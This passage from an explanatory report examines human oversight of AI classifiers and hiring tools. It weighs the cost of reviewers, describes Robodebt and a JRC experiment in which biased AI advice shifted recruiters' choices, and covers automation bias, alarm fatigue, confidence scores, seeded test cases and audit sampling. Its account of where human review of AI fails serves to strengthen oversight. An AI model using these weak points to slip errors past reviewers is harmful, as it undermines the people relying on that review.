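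Whether the service should have reviewers at all depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Suppose a miss is 99 times as bad, and count each false alarm as one unit of harm. Blocking all 2,930 flagged items without review stops 1,980 harmless ones, which adds up to 1,980 units. Reviewers who rescue every harmless item but release 48 harmful ones cause about 4,700 units, even before counting their wages. They would have to release fewer than about 2% of the harmful items to be worth having. They could try to do this by releasing only items they were very sure about, but then more harmless items would stay blocked.

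Management can undermine review even when there are enough staff. The EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched income records to recover welfare payments. Employees were formally responsible for checking the automated debt notices, but performance targets rewarded the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review. A deployer that sets such targets would struggle to show that its reviewers have the authority and support Article 26 requires.

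### Do reviewers catch errors and bias?

The most relevant experiment comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had done an arithmetic task and played a lending game, and participants earned more if they chose someone who had performed well.

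One group decided alone. Another got advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. The third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two AIs equally often. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

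Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following the AI would have earned most of them more. This was therefore not a simple case of automation bias. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants were averse to the algorithm and overrode it partly to suit their own preferences. An employer that checked only for excessive agreement with the AI would probably have found nothing wrong, yet the generic AI's advice still changed which gender was at a disadvantage. To detect that change, the employer would have had to compare outcomes for men and women.

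The experiment was simpler than real hiring, and participants saw only six facts about each applicant. But they got a clearer warning about bias than most recruiters are likely to get. The 13 participants in follow-up interviews put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

Medical studies give stronger evidence of over-reliance. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, regardless of experience. In another experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments, and their accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Adding explanations to the CV assistant could therefore make people more likely to accept its mistakes.

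Some laboratory results may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine tested online workers with no stake in the task. When specialists did tasks from their own jobs, the evidence was much weaker or absent. However, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites a recruiting study in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had high-quality AI, apparently because the experienced recruiters had stopped paying attention.

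High agreement is also hard to interpret. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed it in 95% of cases. That could mean the system was usually right or that officers often accepted its mistakes, so an auditor needs to know what happened when it was wrong.

### Too many alarms, and scores that mislead

About two thirds of the 2,930 items in the queue are harmless, so reviewers quickly learn that most alarms are false. People in that position tend to stop taking alarms seriously, which is known as alarm fatigue. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computerised drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were probably irrelevant, but a doctor who has dismissed 20 in a row may also dismiss one that matters. The EDPS argues that after a missed alert, investigators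 should ask why the system produced an unmanageable number of alerts before blaming the operator.

Displaying a confidence score, as the EDPS recommends, could help reviewers decide where to look harder, but the evidence is mixed. In a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, confidence scores helped people judge when to trust an AI but did not make the joint human-AI decisions more accurate. An overconfident guardrail would also mislead reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that a reviewer who sees only a risk score has to either repeat the work or defer to the classifier. A recruiter would probably learn more from the CV passage an answer is based on than from a score of 0.74.

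### Making review more effective

According to the EDPS, research has shown that direct exposure to a system's failures during training can reduce automation bias. Recruiters using the CV assistant could practise on answers that look well supported but confuse two employers or count overlapping jobs twice.

Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the system's output. This takes longer, so it doesn't suit emergencies, and it works only partly for escalated items because reviewers already know the system's confidence was low. Mixing in some items that the guardrail did not flag would make the queue less predictable.

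Seeded test cases measure whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport security software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable times and tells screeners at once whether they found them. If test cases made up 1% of the service's queue, they would add about 29 items and less than 90 minutes of work a day. Each of the 18 reviewers would see around 32 in 20 working days. That would give only a rough estimate of each reviewer's error rate, but the team's combined results would provide the estimate of r required for the review rule.

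These measures find the guardrail's confident errors only if someone also checks items it did not flag. In the example, only 50 of the 97,070 unflagged items are harmful. A random audit would need about 5,800 items for a 95% chance of including even one harmful item. That would take 290 hours, twice the daily review time, or about 15 hours a day if spread over 20 days. The CV assistant is much easier to audit because a larger share of its released answers is wrong.

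The EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where risk is high or confidence is low. This finds more errors per hour of review, but the audit must still include some randomly chosen high-confidence items, because escalation never covers them. Audits also come too late to prevent errors, and people outside the sample may never learn of an error that affected them. An employer that finds a wrongly rejected applicant should therefore reopen that decision and look for other applicants rejected by the same mistake.
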